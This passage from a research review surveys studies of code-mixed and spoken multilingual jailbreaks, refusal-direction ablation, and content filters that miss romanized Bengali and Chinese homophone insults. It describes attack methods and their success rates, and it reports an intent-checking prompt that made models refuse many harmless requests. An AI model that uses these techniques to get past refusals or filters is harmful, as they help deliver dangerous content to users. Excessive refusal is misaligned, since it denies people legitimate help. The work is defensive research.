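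The paper's headline claim, that mixed-language requests produce 46.7% more successful attacks than English ones, is hard to reconcile with these results. The attack success rate rose by 91% for GPT-4o and by 138% for Mistral. Qwen's rate on mixed-language requests was also 46.7%.

When a language model translated the requests instead of people, GPT-4o's rate on mixed text fell to 23.5% and its comprehension score rose to 87%. Yoo and colleagues think the human translations used more slang and indirect language, which made the harmful intent harder to detect.

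GPT-4o understood 99% of harmless questions in English, 83% in mixed text and 80% in Bengali. This matches the pattern in the reasoning tests by Mohamed and colleagues, where mixed text was harder than English but easier than a language the models were weak in. Unsafe answers didn't follow this pattern as clearly, so something other than poor comprehension may be involved.

### Spoken requests in two languages

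Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani (2026), in *SpeechJBB*, tested more realistic mixtures of two languages in each request. They translated 100 harmful requests and 100 similar but harmless ones from English into French, German, Italian and Spanish. GPT-4o then mixed the five languages in all ten pairs, native speakers checked the results, and a synthetic voice read them aloud. Nine models that accept audio responded to the recordings.

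Another model, GPT-4.1, classified each answer as a refusal, an irrelevant answer, or an answer that at least partly helped with the harmful request. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the models helped with.

| Model | One language | English and another | Two languages other than English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.7 | 2.6 | 7.9 |
| Gemma 3n | 4.6 | 3.8 | 14.2 |
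| Qwen3-Omni | 5.2 | 7.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 6.8 | 7.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 8.8 | 10.8 | 15.7 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 23.6 | 24.0 | 27.8 |
| Gemma 4 | 24.2 | 29.8 | 33.0 |
| SALMoNN | 24.8 | 19.5 | 10.7 |
| Voxtral | 46.8 | 47.8 | 49.8 |

Mixing English with another language made little difference on average (17.0%, compared with 16.4% for a single language). Mixing two non-English languages raised the average to 20.9%.

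The single-language average includes English, in which the models were usually safest, so it isn't quite the right comparison for a mixture of other languages, such as French and German. But it can be used to calculate an upper limit for the other four languages. GPT-4o's single-language average was 6.8%, so even if it had never helped with a harmful request in English, its average for the other four could be at most 6.8% × 5/4, or 8.5%. On mixtures of those four languages, it helped with 16.8% of harmful requests. For six of the nine models, the rate on these mixtures is above the corresponding limit.

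The six pairs use each of the four languages equally often, so weaker safety in particular languages can't explain the gap. This is the best evidence in these studies that mixing languages can itself weaken refusals.

SALMoNN is the clear exception, but its answers are weak evidence about safety because it also refused 62% of harmless single-language requests and failed almost completely at transcribing speech.

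The fall in refusals is more certain than the rise in harmful answers. Refusals fell from 82% for requests in a single language to 70% for requests mixing two languages other than English, and they fell in eight of the nine models. When two people checked a sample of GPT-4.1's grades, they agreed with it least often on this kind of mixture (77%), but most of the disagreements were about whether an answer was irrelevant or harmful, not whether it was a refusal.

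Ceccatelli and colleagues also tested how much refusals depend on recognising particular words by adding meaningless invented words to the requests while keeping the original words. In single-language requests, adding half as many invented words as real ones raised the rate of harmful answers from 16.4% to 23.6%, a bigger increase than from mixing two languages other than English. Models seldom gave the invented words a harmful meaning. These requests contained only one real language, so refusals can weaken without a conflict between two languages.

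### Does poor comprehension explain the failures?

The models tested in *SpeechJBB* understood speech that mixed languages less well. They helped with 71% of harmless requests in a single language and 56% of those that mixed two languages other than English, while the share of irrelevant answers rose from 5% to 17%.

However, a model has to understand a harmful request to help with it. Harmful answers became more common, whereas poor comprehension alone should have made them rarer. Ceccatelli and colleagues also point to Voxtral, which solved 73% of a set of spoken mathematics problems but helped with harmful requests more often than any other model.

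This rules out a complete failure to understand as the main cause. But a model might understand what to produce and miss the details that make the request harmful, especially if those details are in its weaker language. A comprehension test that requires only the topic or a relevant answer wouldn't detect this.

### Newer models and the language of each part

Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, tested whether it matters which part of a request is in another language. They split each harmful request into an instruction, which names what the assistant should produce, and a description of the harmful activity. They machine-translated one or both parts into Spanish or Chinese and left the connecting words in English. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers that four models gave to 190 requests in October 2026.

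| Parts not in English | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek | GPT-5.4-mini | Mistral Small 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 11.1 |
| Instruction in Spanish | 3.7 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 11.6 |
| Harmful activity in Spanish | 9.6 | 10.0 | 0.5 | 22.6 |
| Both in Spanish | 10.1 | 8.9 | 0.0 | 21.6 |
| Instruction in Chinese | 5.3 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 18.9 |
| Harmful activity in Chinese | 9.1 | 3.7 | 1.1 | 19.5 |
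| Both in Chinese | 11.1 | 5.8 | 0.0 | 23.7 |

GPT-5.4-mini almost never gave an unsafe answer, and it refused at least 97% of the requests in every combination. So mixing languages doesn't always weaken refusals, at least for languages this widely used. The other three models gave roughly two to five times as many unsafe answers when the harmful activity was in Spanish. All four models are smaller or older than the strongest current models, whose rates may differ.

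Translating both parts into Spanish had about the same effect as translating only the harmful activity. This suggests that the language of the harmful part matters more than having the two parts in different languages. But the descriptions of harmful activities are longer than the instructions (an average of 14 characters versus five in Chinese), so the amount of foreign text may explain some of the difference.

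The comparison between the instruction and the harmful activity is also statistically uncertain. Gemini refused about five percentage points more often when the instruction was in Spanish or Chinese than when the harmful activity was. Only Mistral's difference in Spanish, nearly 14 points, remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

For DeepSeek, which a Chinese company develops, Chinese made less difference than Spanish, as one would expect if its safety training covers Chinese better. Zhou and colleagues suggest that uneven training across languages may have caused their results, but they didn't test this. They also report no results for requests entirely in Spanish or Chinese, so the experiment can't separate the effect of mixing languages from the effect of the languages themselves.

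As in the speech tests, comprehension doesn't explain the pattern well. Gemini could correctly restate both parts of 70% of the prompts. Among those prompts, the gaps between translating the instruction and translating the harmful activity were about as large as before.

Machines produced the mixed text in all three benchmarks, so the benchmark rates may be a poor guide to how often bilingual users get unsafe answers. People wrote the mixed prompts in *Going PLACES* (2026), but that project used them to test content filters rather than refusals.

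### A refusal direction that languages share

When models refuse less often in some languages, the evidence points to a shared refusal mechanism that those languages trigger too weakly, rather than to separate mechanisms for each language that training strengthened unequally.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, looked for a refusal direction in 14 languages. They ran harmful and harmless requests through a model and subtracted one average activation vector from the other:

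r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests)

The researchers tried this at several layers and tokens, and chose the direction whose removal reduced refusals most. Directions from different languages were nearly parallel. When they removed the German, Chinese or Thai direction, the models complied with about 90% or more of harmful requests in nearly every language. Adding the English, German or Thai direction brought compliance close to zero in most languages.

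Yet before any change, the same models complied at very different rates across languages. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English, 3.5% in German, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute these differences to how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests in each language. In English, the activations for the two kinds of request form clearly distinct clusters. In other languages the clusters are closer together, and the harmful requests that the model fails to refuse lie between them.

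As a simplified example, suppose that a model uses the same direction r for English and Korean, and refuses when the readout along r is above 5. If harmful requests average 8 in English and 5.5 in Korean, with the same spread, the model will refuse nearly all the English ones but fail to refuse many of the Korean ones.

However, separation doesn't fully explain the compliance rates. Wang and colleagues used the silhouette score, which is higher when clusters are compact and far apart. In Llama 3.1 8B, the score was 0.50 for English, 0.32 for Yoruba and 0.22 for German, although the model refused far more often in German than in Yoruba. They think Yoruba scored well because its harmful requests formed a compact cluster, even though it was poorly separated from the harmless one.

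Yoruba was the only language in the study with very little training data. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) added Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, and repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5-14B. The table shows how often the model complied with harmful requests before and after Ivanova added the English refusal direction to its activations.

| Language | Before | After adding the English direction |
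|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 25% | 1% |
| Bashkir | 88% | 41% |
| Tajik | 92% | 43% |

The model complied with 4.9% of the requests in English and 61.5% in Yoruba. An answer counted as compliance if a classifier didn't detect a refusal, so these rates include vague and useless answers. In Belarusian, the compliance rate was about 25%, but only about 16% of the answers were harmful.

The English direction restored some refusals even in Bashkir and Tajik, so the refusal mechanism is present in those languages, but the model seems less able to detect harm in them. The directions Ivanova extracted from Bashkir and Tajik had little reliable effect in any language. At the layer used for the experiment, the Bashkir direction was almost at right angles to the English one, although the two were more similar in later layers.

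Google's translation service translated the requests, and Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian rather than native knowledge of the three languages. The models may therefore have complied with some requests because the translations lost the harmful meaning.

These requests didn't mix languages, so refusals can fail almost completely without any conflict between languages. If a mixed request contains Tajik, a model may fail to detect the harm only because it would also fail to detect it in an all-Tajik request. A test of mixing therefore also needs requests written entirely in each language.

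### Harmful words that carry less weight

Banerjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Attributional Safety Failures in Large Language Models under Code-Mixed Perturbations*, studied which words a model relies on when it answers a mixed request. They mixed English with each of ten other languages, with the other language supplying the grammar and about 60% of the text. On requests about widely recognised harms, unsafe answers rose from 9% in English to 68% in mixed text for a small Phi model, from 28% to 49% for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 18% to 72% for Mistral 7B.

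The increases for Phi and Mistral are much larger than those Yoo and colleagues found, but the ten languages were not tested on their own, so the drop in safety could come from the languages, the mixing or both.

To estimate how much each word contributed to an answer, the researchers used integrated gradients. This method gradually changes the input from a neutral baseline to the actual text and adds up the effect of each word on the output. They then ranked the words and gave each a score of 1 divided by its rank, so a word that drops from first to fourth place goes from 1 to 0.25.

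When a model answered a request safely in English but harmfully in mixed text, the words most closely related to harm tended to rank lower in the mixed version. In one example, "destruction" had a contribution of 0.92 on a scale from 0 to 1, while its Hindi counterpart, *nuksan*, had 0.33. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the model no longer recognises the harmful intent.

The drop in rank could also be a result of the harmful answer rather than its cause. Integrated gradients measures what contributed to the answer the model gave, and the words that matter most for a refusal may matter less for an answer that complies. The ranks changed little when the English and mixed answers were both safe or both harmful, which is consistent with the ranks partly reflecting the type of answer.

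A second experiment makes it harder to attribute the unsafe answers to the harmful words alone. The researchers translated only the most toxic words of an English request into the other language. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers from Mistral 7B.

| Other language | All English | One toxic word translated | Two toxic words translated | Fully mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 20 | 28 | 18 | 64 |
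| Spanish | 19 | 51 | 39 | 76 |

Translating only the toxic words had much less effect than mixing the whole request, especially in Bengali, which suggests that the failure did not come only from models not recognising those words. Translating the less toxic words instead produced unsafe answers about 65% of the time on average, close to the 72% for fully mixed requests.

Banerjee and colleagues infer that the context around the toxic words matters more for recognising harm than the words themselves. This is compatible with the results of Zhou and colleagues, who translated the whole description of a harmful activity, including its context.

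Spelling can have a similar effect. Aswal and Jaiswal (2025), in *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs*, argue that tokenizers split informally respelled words into harmless-looking pieces that safety training doesn't teach models to recognise.

### Could language features interfere with refusal?

Language features could interfere with refusal if their directions overlap negatively with the refusal direction. As in the toy models, each active language feature would then lower the refusal readout in proportion to its strength, and the model might fail to refuse. This would happen in single-language requests too, so it could help explain why refusals vary between languages.

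Mixing languages doesn't automatically lower the readout more than using either language alone. Suppose the French and German features each lower the readout by 1 when fully active. If both are half active on a mixed request, they lower it by ½ + ½ = 1, the same as either language alone. They would lower it more only if their combined strength were greater than that of a single language. In Deng and colleagues' experiments on foreign nouns, both languages' features could be active on a word, but the context weakened the feature for the word's own language.

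This simple kind of interference therefore doesn't fully explain the results in *SpeechJBB* for mixtures of two languages other than English. Both languages could be strongly active, or interference could distort the features that represent harm before the model decides whether to refuse. But a model could also fail simply because its safety training included few harmful requests in mixed speech.

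Banerjee and colleagues attribute the failures in their study to "multilingual interference", but they measured how much words contributed to an answer, not whether feature directions overlapped. Wang and colleagues, like Ivanova, compared refusal directions across languages, but did not compare them with the directions that represent the languages themselves. None of these experiments shows that interference between language features weakens refusal.

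Several of the results are easier to explain by gaps in safety training than by feature interference, though they don't rule interference out. Models fail to refuse harmful requests written entirely in Tajik or Yoruba, invented words weaken refusals without adding another language, and GPT-5.4-mini refuses nearly all the requests that mix English with Spanish or Chinese.

A test like the one suggested for wrong answers would also work for refusals. Researchers would start with a model that reliably refuses a set of harmful requests in French and in German, but not in a mixture of the two. They would use the overlap between each language feature and the refusal direction to predict which mixed requests the model will fail to refuse, then remove that overlap and check whether the refusals return. They would also check that the model still answers harmless mixed requests, since a change that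 made it refuse everything would restore the refusals too.

### Making refusals more consistent

Ceccatelli and colleagues tried the easiest remedy, which was to instruct the audio models to restate unclear requests in English and check the user's intent before answering. The table shows the percentages of harmful and harmless requests that five of the models refused, averaged over all the single languages and mixtures.

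| Model | Harmful, before | Harmful, after | Harmless, before | Harmless, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94 | 91 | 22 | 39 |
| GPT-4o | 87 | 88 | 11 | 89 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 88 | 95 | 19 | 62 |
| Gemma 4 | 66 | 89 | 16 | 44 |
| Voxtral | 45 | 72 | 7 | 69 |

The instruction helped the weakest models refuse more harmful requests, but it also made them refuse many more harmless ones. GPT-4o gained almost nothing and became nearly unusable on these requests. This may be partly because the harmless requests closely resemble the harmful ones, so a model checking for bad intent can flag both.

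Adding the refusal direction works better on harmful requests in some languages than in others, as the results for Belarusian show. But it pushes every request towards refusal, so it would probably have the same side effect unless the model applied it selectively. Wang and colleagues suggest it would be better to make models separate harmful requests from harmless ones more clearly in languages other than English.

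Safety training in more languages could do this, but good examples are expensive to produce for every language. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a cheaper method that uses translations of the requests and doesn't need answers in languages with little data. The method adds a penalty to existing safety training to encourage a model's representations of the same request in different languages to point in the same direction.

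If the method works, a harmful request in Tajik should produce an activation vector that points the same way as its English translation, and the refusal mechanism that works in English should detect both. Bu and colleagues report that the method made several types of model safer across languages, with limited loss of general ability. A vector that points the right way could still fail to trigger a refusal if it is too short.

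*MPO* (2025) measures how strongly a model prefers safe answers to unsafe ones in its strongest language, then trains it to have an equally strong preference in other languages. In tests on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen2.5, it outperformed earlier methods of multilingual safety training without reducing general ability in other languages. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) adds a dataset for training and testing refusals in 12 European languages.

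If models answer harmful mixed-language requests mainly because safety training covered one of the languages poorly, training them to refuse consistently in each language should help. It may help less with mixtures like those in *SpeechJBB*, where most of the models tested were less safe than their results in the individual languages would suggest. Ceccatelli and colleagues recommend including code-switched speech in safety training. To check whether this is necessary, researchers could train one model only on single-language examples and another on the same amount of data with mixed-language examples included, then compare both on harmful and harmless mixed requests.

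## Do content filters miss mixed-language text and wordplay?

Content filters miss some harmful text when it mixes languages, but an unfamiliar script can matter much more. When researchers replaced some of the words in unsafe Bengali prompts with English, Hindi or Urdu ones, three filters missed only slightly more prompts. When the same prompts were written in Latin letters, two of the three missed about twice as many. Wordplay based on sound is also hard for filters. In a Chinese test, language models from 2024 and early 2025 missed 42–58% of the abusive posts. Filters also flag harmless mixed text and wordplay, and in a Tamil-English test these false alarms were more common than misses.

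### How a filter differs from a refusal

A guard model reads a prompt or an answer and labels it, for example as "safe" or "unsafe". The operator decides what to do with flagged text. Social media filters work similarly, often giving each post a toxicity score that the operator compares with a threshold.

A chat model that can't understand a harmful request usually can't help with it either, but a guard model still has to choose a label. It lets harmful requests through if it treats unfamiliar text as safe, and blocks harmless ones if it treats that text as unsafe. A low rate of missed harm therefore means little unless the rate of false alarms is also low.

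### Prompts from Ghana, Nigeria and India

For *Going PLACES*, students at four universities in Ghana, Nigeria and India looked for prompts that made image generators produce harmful pictures. They submitted more than 20,000 different prompts, about 20% of which switched language within a sentence. One asked for a group of *dabbobi* (animals) on a ranch in the Nigerian state of Kano.

The researchers ran the mixed prompts through two text filters, the guard model ShieldGemma and the toxicity scorer Perspective API. They then translated the non-English parts into English with Google Translate and ran the filters again. The table shows the percentage of prompts with each combination of labels.

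| Labels | ShieldGemma | Perspective API |
|---|---|---|
| Safe in both versions | 93.0 | 74.1 |
| Unsafe in English, safe when mixed | 2.1 | 5.3 |
| Safe in English, unsafe when mixed | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Unsafe in both versions | 3.3 | 15.7 |

ShieldGemma passed 39% of the prompts it had flagged in English when they were written in mixed languages, and Perspective API passed 25%. For instance, a filter passed a prompt about a man serving raw pork in a *masjid* but flagged the English translation, which used "mosque".

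But the opposite change was almost as common. For example, a filter flagged a prompt for a man holding *igiya* but passed the English translation, which said "rope". Although the filters often judged the two versions of a prompt differently, they flagged mixed text nearly as often as English overall. ShieldGemma flagged 4.9% of the mixed prompts and 5.5% of the translations, while Perspective API flagged 20.6% and 20.9%.

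Some of the disagreement may come from the translation. Google Translate can choose a harsher or milder word, or misread slang, and even rewording an English prompt might change its label. The researchers didn't measure how often that happens, and they had no independent judgement of which label was right. The students submitted prompts because the resulting pictures were harmful, and their training encouraged innocent-sounding wording, so "safe" may often be a fair label for the text.

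The Perspective API results will soon be mainly of historical interest, because the service will shut down after December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) discusses what the shutdown means for studies that use the API as a measuring tool.

### The same Bengali prompts in three forms

In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of script from the effect of mixing languages. They collected 10,245 Bengali prompts and labelled each as safe, offensive, harmful or severe, based on its category in the original dataset. Each prompt had a version in Bengali script, one in Latin letters, and a mixed one in which English, Hindi or Urdu words replaced about 40% of the Bengali words. The mixed version kept each language in its usual script.

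The table shows how three guard models did on the 2,049 test prompts. Misses are the percentage of unsafe prompts that a model labelled safe, and false alarms are the percentage of safe prompts that it labelled unsafe.

| Guard model | Misses: Bengali script | Misses: mixed | Misses: Latin letters | False alarms: Bengali script | False alarms: mixed | False alarms: Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
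| Llama Guard 3 | 57.3 | 60.1 | 51.8 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 19.8 |
| PolyGuard | 32.7 | 35.2 | 60.4 | 2.3 | 2.4 | 5.6 |
| IndicGuard | 30.3 | 32.3 | 62.9 | 10.6 | 9.9 | 4.7 |

Mixing languages raised the miss rates by only two or three percentage points, but writing Bengali in Latin letters almost doubled them for PolyGuard and more than doubled them for IndicGuard. Llama Guard 3 missed fewer unsafe prompts in Latin letters, but it also flagged a fifth of the safe ones, so it was no better at telling safe prompts from unsafe ones. Six general language models used as filters showed the same pattern as PolyGuard and IndicGuard. On average, they missed 47% of unsafe prompts in Bengali script, 49% in mixed text and 63% in Latin letters.

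The Latin-letter prompts kept the original Bengali words, so a conflict between two languages isn't needed to explain these failures. Bengali has no standard spelling in Latin letters, and several Bengali letters become the same Latin one. Latin letters might also activate features that a model associates with English, but Kabir and colleagues couldn't test this because they looked only at the models' outputs.

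Command A+, one of the six language models, shows how filtering differs from refusing. As a filter, it missed 49% of unsafe prompts in Bengali script and 88% in Latin letters. But when it was given the harmful and severe prompts to answer, it helped with 32% in Bengali script and only 18% in Latin letters. It apparently didn't understand many of the prompts in Latin letters, which made it a worse filter but also less able to help.

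Even an imperfect guard model can reduce harm, because the chat model behind it may refuse what the guard misses. Without a guard, the six models helped with an average of 36% of harmful and severe prompts in Bengali script. IndicGuard would have cut this to 17%. For prompts in Latin letters, it would have cut the average from 34% to 23%. But IndicGuard also flagged 63% of the merely offensive prompts in Bengali script, which Kabir and colleagues think a model should answer safely and usefully.

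### What training on all three forms recovers

Kabir and colleagues also trained a small classifier, BanglaShield, on either one form of the prompts or all three. The table shows its macro-F1, the average of its scores on the four labels, which is 100 if every label is right.

| Training text | Tested on Bengali script | Tested on mixed text | Tested on Latin letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali script | 87.2 | 76.3 | 39.4 |
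| Mixed | 81.2 | 85.9 | 42.9 |
| Latin letters | 44.7 | 34.6 | 80.2 |
| All three | 87.8 | 88.3 | 84.4 |

Training on Bengali script carried over fairly well to mixed text, and vice versa, but neither helped much with Latin letters. Training on all three forms removed most of the gap, which suggests that the classifier lacked suitable examples rather than the capacity to handle them. However, the combined training used three versions of the same prompts, so it also included three times as many examples.

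The full classifier missed at most 1% of unsafe prompts in any form, but it would probably do worse in practice. The training and test prompts came from the same collections, and 83% of the safe test prompts were product reviews that the researchers had turned into customer requests using fixed templates. A classifier could learn to recognise the templates and label nearly everything else unsafe.

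The mixed prompts also differ from what bilingual people write. A program translated each Bengali sentence into English, matched the words in the two versions and replaced a random selection of the Bengali words with their English matches, without following the grammar of either language. Nobody checked the results by hand. In one example, where a customer wants to know how to ask a seller for help, the program replaced the Bengali word for "help" with the English "for" and lost the grammatical ending on "seller".

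The test also doesn't cover mixed text written entirely in Latin letters, which is common online. A study of Hindi-English posts suggests that filters may do badly on it. In *Conditional Reliability of Toxicity Signals for Multilingual and Code-Mixed Abuse Detection*, Chebolu, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested Detoxify, an English toxicity classifier. It caught 98.5% of abusive posts with English profanity but only 6.7% of those with Hindi slurs in Latin letters. A classifier for Indian languages caught 49% of the first group and 13% of the second.

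Mixing languages therefore hides little if the insult is in a language and spelling that the filter knows. Similarly, Zhou and colleagues found that refusals seem to depend more on the language of the harmful part of a request than on the language of the rest. Das and colleagues reported low toxicity scores, but these can't settle the question because the researchers seem to have mixed languages mainly in the text around the toxic passages.

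### Abuse hidden by similar sounds

Many Chinese characters sound alike, and people sometimes use this to disguise insults. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2024) tested how well filters handle this in *ToxiCloakCN*. They took 4,582 sentences from social media, half of them offensive, and used a program to replace 30% of the characters with others that sound the same. The table shows macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 1.

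| Filter | Original sentences | After replacement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.796 | 0.727 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.700 | 0.669 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.689 | 0.666 |
| COLDetector | 0.625 | 0.582 |
| List of offensive words | 0.300 | 0.003 |

The word list failed because the offensive words no longer matched its entries. But its final score can't be an ordinary macro-F1, because a filter that flagged nothing would score about 0.33 on this test. Scores for the language models and COLDetector, a classifier trained on Chinese offensive language, fell by only 0.02–0.07.

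People choose replacements more creatively than this program did. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) collected 500 real posts from the Chinese platform RedNote. Half used similar-sounding words to disguise an insult. One compares someone to water and ends with a made-up word for "boiling stuff" that sounds like "worthless trash". The other half were harmless jokes or typing errors. The table shows how many mistakes five models made.

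| Model | Offensive posts missed, of 250 | Harmless posts flagged, of 250 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 141 | 6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 132 | 16 |
| o3-mini | 114 | 19 |
| QwQ-32B | 107 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 104 | 38 |

All five models missed more than 40% of the offensive posts, and the models that missed fewer also flagged more harmless posts. The researchers didn't test versions with the original words restored, so the results don't show how many misses the wordplay caused.

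The models did worst when other Chinese characters replaced the offensive ones. Qwen2.5 72B had an F1 score of 0.57 on these posts and 0.89 on posts that used Latin letters. The altered sentence can look ordinary. For example, an insult meaning "This idiot has gone crazy" becomes "This building is sheltered from the wind". GPT-4o analysed the literal meaning of that sentence step by step and found nothing offensive. Asking it to reason step by step increased its misses from 141 to 157. When asked about puns, models often find ones that aren't there, but here they overlooked a second meaning even though the prompt mentioned that the text might use similar sounds.

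Adding pinyin, the standard spelling of Chinese pronunciation in Latin letters, reduced GPT-4o's misses to 125 but raised its false alarms from six to nine. In Xiao and colleagues' results, pinyin also raised GPT-4o's score on the altered sentences from 0.727 to 0.741, though the smaller models did worse and the researchers had concluded that pinyin didn't help. GPT-4o's results suggest that part of the problem is recovering the sound of a word, as with the hidden words in puns. Interference between two meanings wouldn't explain as easily why pinyin helps.

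### Double meanings in Spanish lyrics

Reggaeton and trap lyrics often refer to sex through slang and metaphor. A line about knowing someone's favourite "poses", for example, contains no word that a simple filter would block. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Automatic Detection of Sexually Explicit Content*, Zamacola Sánchez de Lamadrid and Garrido-Merchán (2026) trained a GPT model on 100 Spanish-language songs that an expert had labelled as explicit or not.

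On 30 new songs, the model missed three of the 15 explicit ones and flagged two of the 15 harmless ones. The researchers gave it feedback on its mistakes and tested it on another 30 songs, where it missed four explicit songs and flagged no harmless ones. The researchers describe this as a large improvement in precision, but with so few songs, and different ones in each test, the improvement could easily be due to chance.

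They also compared the trained model with standard ChatGPT on about 50 other songs. The trained model matched the expert's labels on 59.2% of the songs and ChatGPT did on 55.1%, a difference of about two songs. The paper reports a 14-percentage-point advantage, apparently because it subtracts ChatGPT's rate of disagreement (44.9%) from the trained model's rate of agreement. Neither model did well, and since only one expert labelled the songs, some of the disagreement may reflect that person's taste. The results don't show that training solved the problem of double meanings.

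### Harmless text that filters flag

Mixed text can also make a filter stricter. In *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026) trained a hate-speech filter on English and tested it on 3,017 posts in English, in Tamil and in a machine-generated mixture of the two. The filter allowed posts scoring below 0.031, flagged those above 0.80 and sent the rest to a human reviewer. The researchers chose these thresholds using English posts.

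| Version | Hateful posts allowed | Harmless posts flagged | All posts sent to review |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.0% | 6.9% | 13.8% |
| Mixed | 1.1% | 10.4% | 29.7% |
| Tamil | 0.9% | 6.0% | 63.7% |

When the posts were mixed, the filter allowed fewer hateful ones but flagged more harmless ones and sent more than twice as many to review. The decision changed for about 27% of posts. The low threshold for allowing a post probably explains much of this, since even slight suspicion sends a post to a reviewer. The guard models in the Bengali test had only two labels, and usually labelled text they had trouble with as safe.

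The filter flagged more harmless posts in mixed Tamil and English than in either language alone, so its weakness in Tamil doesn't fully explain the errors. One flagged post said there is nothing bad about being a Muslim. In the mixed version, "Muslim" and "problem" were in English, but the word that negates "problem" was in Tamil. The filter may have recognised the English words and missed the negation. In a fully Tamil post, it would have recognised less and been more likely to send the post to review.

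False alarms matter because most posts are harmless. If 1,000 of every 100,000 posts were hateful, switching from English to mixed text would make the filter allow 29 fewer hateful posts but flag about 3,500 more harmless ones. With another hate-speech detector, the same switch raised the share of harmless posts flagged from 2.9% to 43.6%. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues point out that the extra flags and delays could mainly affect communities that often mix languages.

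Slang causes similar problems. Chebolu and colleagues tested filters on 199 harmless posts that contained slang or quoted someone else's abuse. Detoxify flagged 63% of them, and the classifier for Indian languages flagged 45%. The researchers call these posts "false alarms", so they may have chosen them because filters tend to get them wrong. The rates for ordinary slang are probably lower. Fixed rules that looked for threats, extreme slurs and attacks on particular people flagged only 5.5%.

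Chebolu and colleagues then trained a system to weight these three tools according to the context of each post. When they trained it on one Hindi-English dataset and tested it on another, its average macro-F1 was 0.632, against 0.565 for classifiers that didn't use the tools. On Hindi in Latin letters, however, it did no better than those classifiers (0.768 against 0.770).
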